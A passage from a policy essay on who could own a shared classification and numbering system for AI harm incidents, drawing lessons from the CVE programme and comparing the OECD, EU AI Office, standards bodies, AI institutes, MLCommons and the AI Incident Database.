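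The CVE programme published 321 records in 1999. It published more than 67,000 between January and mid-September 2026 (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*). Scanners, patching tools and government warnings all refer to flaws by their CVE numbers, so a security company that stopped using them would leave its customers unable to match its alerts with anyone else's.

CVE's weakness is its dependence on one sponsor. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its federal contract would lapse the next day. CISA extended the contract that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months* gives the contract's value as $57.8 million. Speaking for CISA, Hartman said in *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program* that the problem was contract administration, not a lack of funds. But a lapse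 for either reason could have left users without the service.

CISA has since reportedly given the programme a protected line in its budget. But CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that MITRE won't show the contract even to CVE's board. The EU's cybersecurity agency has launched its own identification system, and some Europeans want EU law to refer to that one instead. One funding scare has given people a reason to split a system they had shared for a quarter of a century.

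The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes an international catalogue of identifiers funded by several governments, charities and companies, with each country or region running its own services on top. CISA argues that private owners would have conflicts of interest and that it should lead the CVE programme, but CISA has its own interest in that decision. Congress has considered putting the programme into law. DiMolfetta's *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) reports officials' warnings that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting.

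### The candidates for AI

None of the likely owners of an AI harm classification combines legal power, secure money and a working record of incidents.

| Candidate | What it can compel | Where its money comes from | What it maintains now |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Nothing, since its recommendations are not binding | Member governments | An incident definition, a reporting framework and a news monitor |
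| Standards bodies | Nothing directly, but laws and contracts can refer to their standards | Members' fees and sales | Standards for managing AI and its risks |
| EU AI Office | Incident reports from providers of systemic-risk models | The EU budget | A reporting channel for those providers |
| Network of national AI institutes | Nothing as a network | Separate national budgets | Shared methods for testing models |
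| MLCommons | Nothing | Mainly its members | Hazard categories for a safety test |
| AI Incident Database with MIT | Nothing | Grants, donations and volunteers' time | Numbered incidents, risk taxonomies and a tracker |

The EU AI Office has the most power, because the European Commission, of which it is part, can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. The Office could ask for a shared incident number and a few common fields in every report. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's incident reports go to different authorities, and nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. Unless the reports are published, outside researchers can't see how the categories are used, so they can't adopt or correct them.

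The OECD is better placed to maintain definitions. Sidhu and colleagues report that the OECD intends its reporting framework as a global benchmark, and the European Commission has said it wants its guidance on serious incidents to align with the OECD's work. Governments already pay for the OECD, so it doesn't depend on a research grant. But neither China nor India is a member, and even members can ignore the framework without losing anything.

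Standards bodies such as ISO have procedures for drafting standards, voting on them and reviewing them regularly. Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, so companies would have a good reason to use any categories in it. But ISO sells most of its standards, which would be a poor arrangement for a codebook that volunteers and journalists need. Its country codes are a better precedent because ISO keeps them up to date and lets people use them for free.

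Nine countries and the EU launched the network of national AI institutes in November 2024. The institutes have tested models together, so they could organise and pay for a field trial of the classification. They would be less dependable as its permanent owners, because each answers to a government whose priorities can change. In 2025, for example, the United States removed the word "safety" from its institute's name.

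MLCommons, an industry consortium, sorts hazardous chatbot responses into 12 categories for its AILuminate test. Meta based the categories of Llama Guard 3, a filter for unsafe content, on MLCommons' scheme, so a classification can spread through software even when no law requires it. But the scheme covers only what a model produces, not what happens to people afterwards. The consortium's members also include companies that build AI models.

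The AI Incident Database is the closest equivalent to CVE, which Paeth and colleagues name as an inspiration for the database. It already gives incidents permanent numbers and accepts reports from anyone, but applying categories has been harder. In 2024, when the database had more than 750 incidents, 214 had labels from the CSET scheme and 188 had labels from Goals, Methods and Failures. MIT's tracker has since used a language model to fill this gap.

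Numbering incidents need not cost much. The database grew by about 750 incidents between the 2024 count and June 2026, or roughly 400 a year. If an editor spent an hour on each, the work would take less than a quarter of a full-time job. Training, translation, software and disputes would cost more, and compulsory reporting could increase the number of incidents many times over. Even so, the hard part is guaranteeing modest funding for decades, which neither the database nor MIT can do alone.

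The organisations could divide the work. The AI Incident Database could issue the numbers, the OECD could maintain the definitions, and regulators could ask for both on their forms. The national institutes could pay for testing. To make someone responsible for the whole scheme, the partners would need a written agreement on who makes the final decision and who takes over the archive if one of them loses its funding.

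### What reporting duties could add

Companies already have to report some incidents. The EU duty for systemic-risk models began in August 2025 for new models and extends to older ones in August 2027. The EU's delayed rules for many high-risk systems start in December 2027. California's law has applied since January 2026. Sidhu and colleagues give its deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which has a 72-hour deadline, and a similar law in Illinois take effect in January 2027.

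These duties give a few large developers a reason to want a common form. A company that loses control of a model might have to report it to authorities in California, New York and the European Union within days. If all three accepted the same core fields, the company could investigate once and add only the answers that each law requires. Mengesha and colleagues see an opportunity to agree on methods before national systems become difficult to change. Each new law makes that agreement more urgent.

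The incentive doesn't apply to most AI harms, because the state laws are meant for catastrophes, not the frauds, deepfakes and wrongful arrests that fill the public databases. The laws also don't require companies to publish their reports, although California's emergency office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

For harms outside these laws, the ICD's history suggests adding a question to forms that people already complete, such as police reports, insurance claims, consumer complaints and hospital injury records. The question could be whether an AI system was involved and, if so, which one. Many answers would be "unknown", but the forms would capture harm to people whom no journalist has interviewed. Governments could also require their suppliers to report incidents in the shared format as a condition of their contracts.

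### The risk of fixing bad categories too early

The main objection to standardising now is that people would build poor categories into laws and software and then be unable to remove them. Even changing a much simpler standard can be disruptive. CVE numbers originally allowed for only 9,999 flaws a year. When the programme needed more, it adopted a longer format, which the CVE Program says affected products, websites and working procedures that relied on the old one. Replacing a confused definition of "manipulation" in several countries' laws would be far harder than changing a number format.

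Categories of AI harm are also new. Few have been tested to see whether different people apply them the same way, and some of those tested did badly. New technology will keep producing cases that don't fit them well.

Mann and Christey answered a similar objection with an example from chemistry. Antoine Lavoisier and his colleagues listed 33 elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Dmitri Mendeleev published the periodic table. The list wrongly included light and heat, but chemists could use the names to compare results while they worked out how the elements were related. Mann and Christey concluded that security experts could name flaws first and argue later about how to classify them.

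The same order would work for AI incidents. If the OECD monitor's two entries for Adam Raine's death both included the AI Incident Database's number for it, 1192, readers would know that both describe the same death. Neither organisation would have to change its categories, and courts and journalists could use the number too.

A small core of facts could come next: the dates, the system, the companies involved, the number of people killed or injured, the money lost and the source for each fact. Later editors could use these facts to reclassify cases if the current categories turned out to be wrong. Categories such as psychological harm and manipulation could remain optional until they had passed a field trial.

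Numbering incidents still requires deciding what counts as one incident. As with the Dutch benefits scandal, that decision would shape the statistics before anyone had chosen a category. Mann and Christey faced the same problem with software. They chose a level more specific than "buffer overflow", a general type of error, but broader than each fault in each program. They expected that entries in existing databases would rarely match their list one to one.

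A core limited to deaths, injuries and financial losses would also favour harms that leave a medical record or a bill. Discrimination and loss of privacy could disappear from the headline figures, and recording them could easily remain optional permanently. To prevent this, the core could include a written description of every other alleged harm, and the owner could set a date for the first field trial before any regulator adopts the form.
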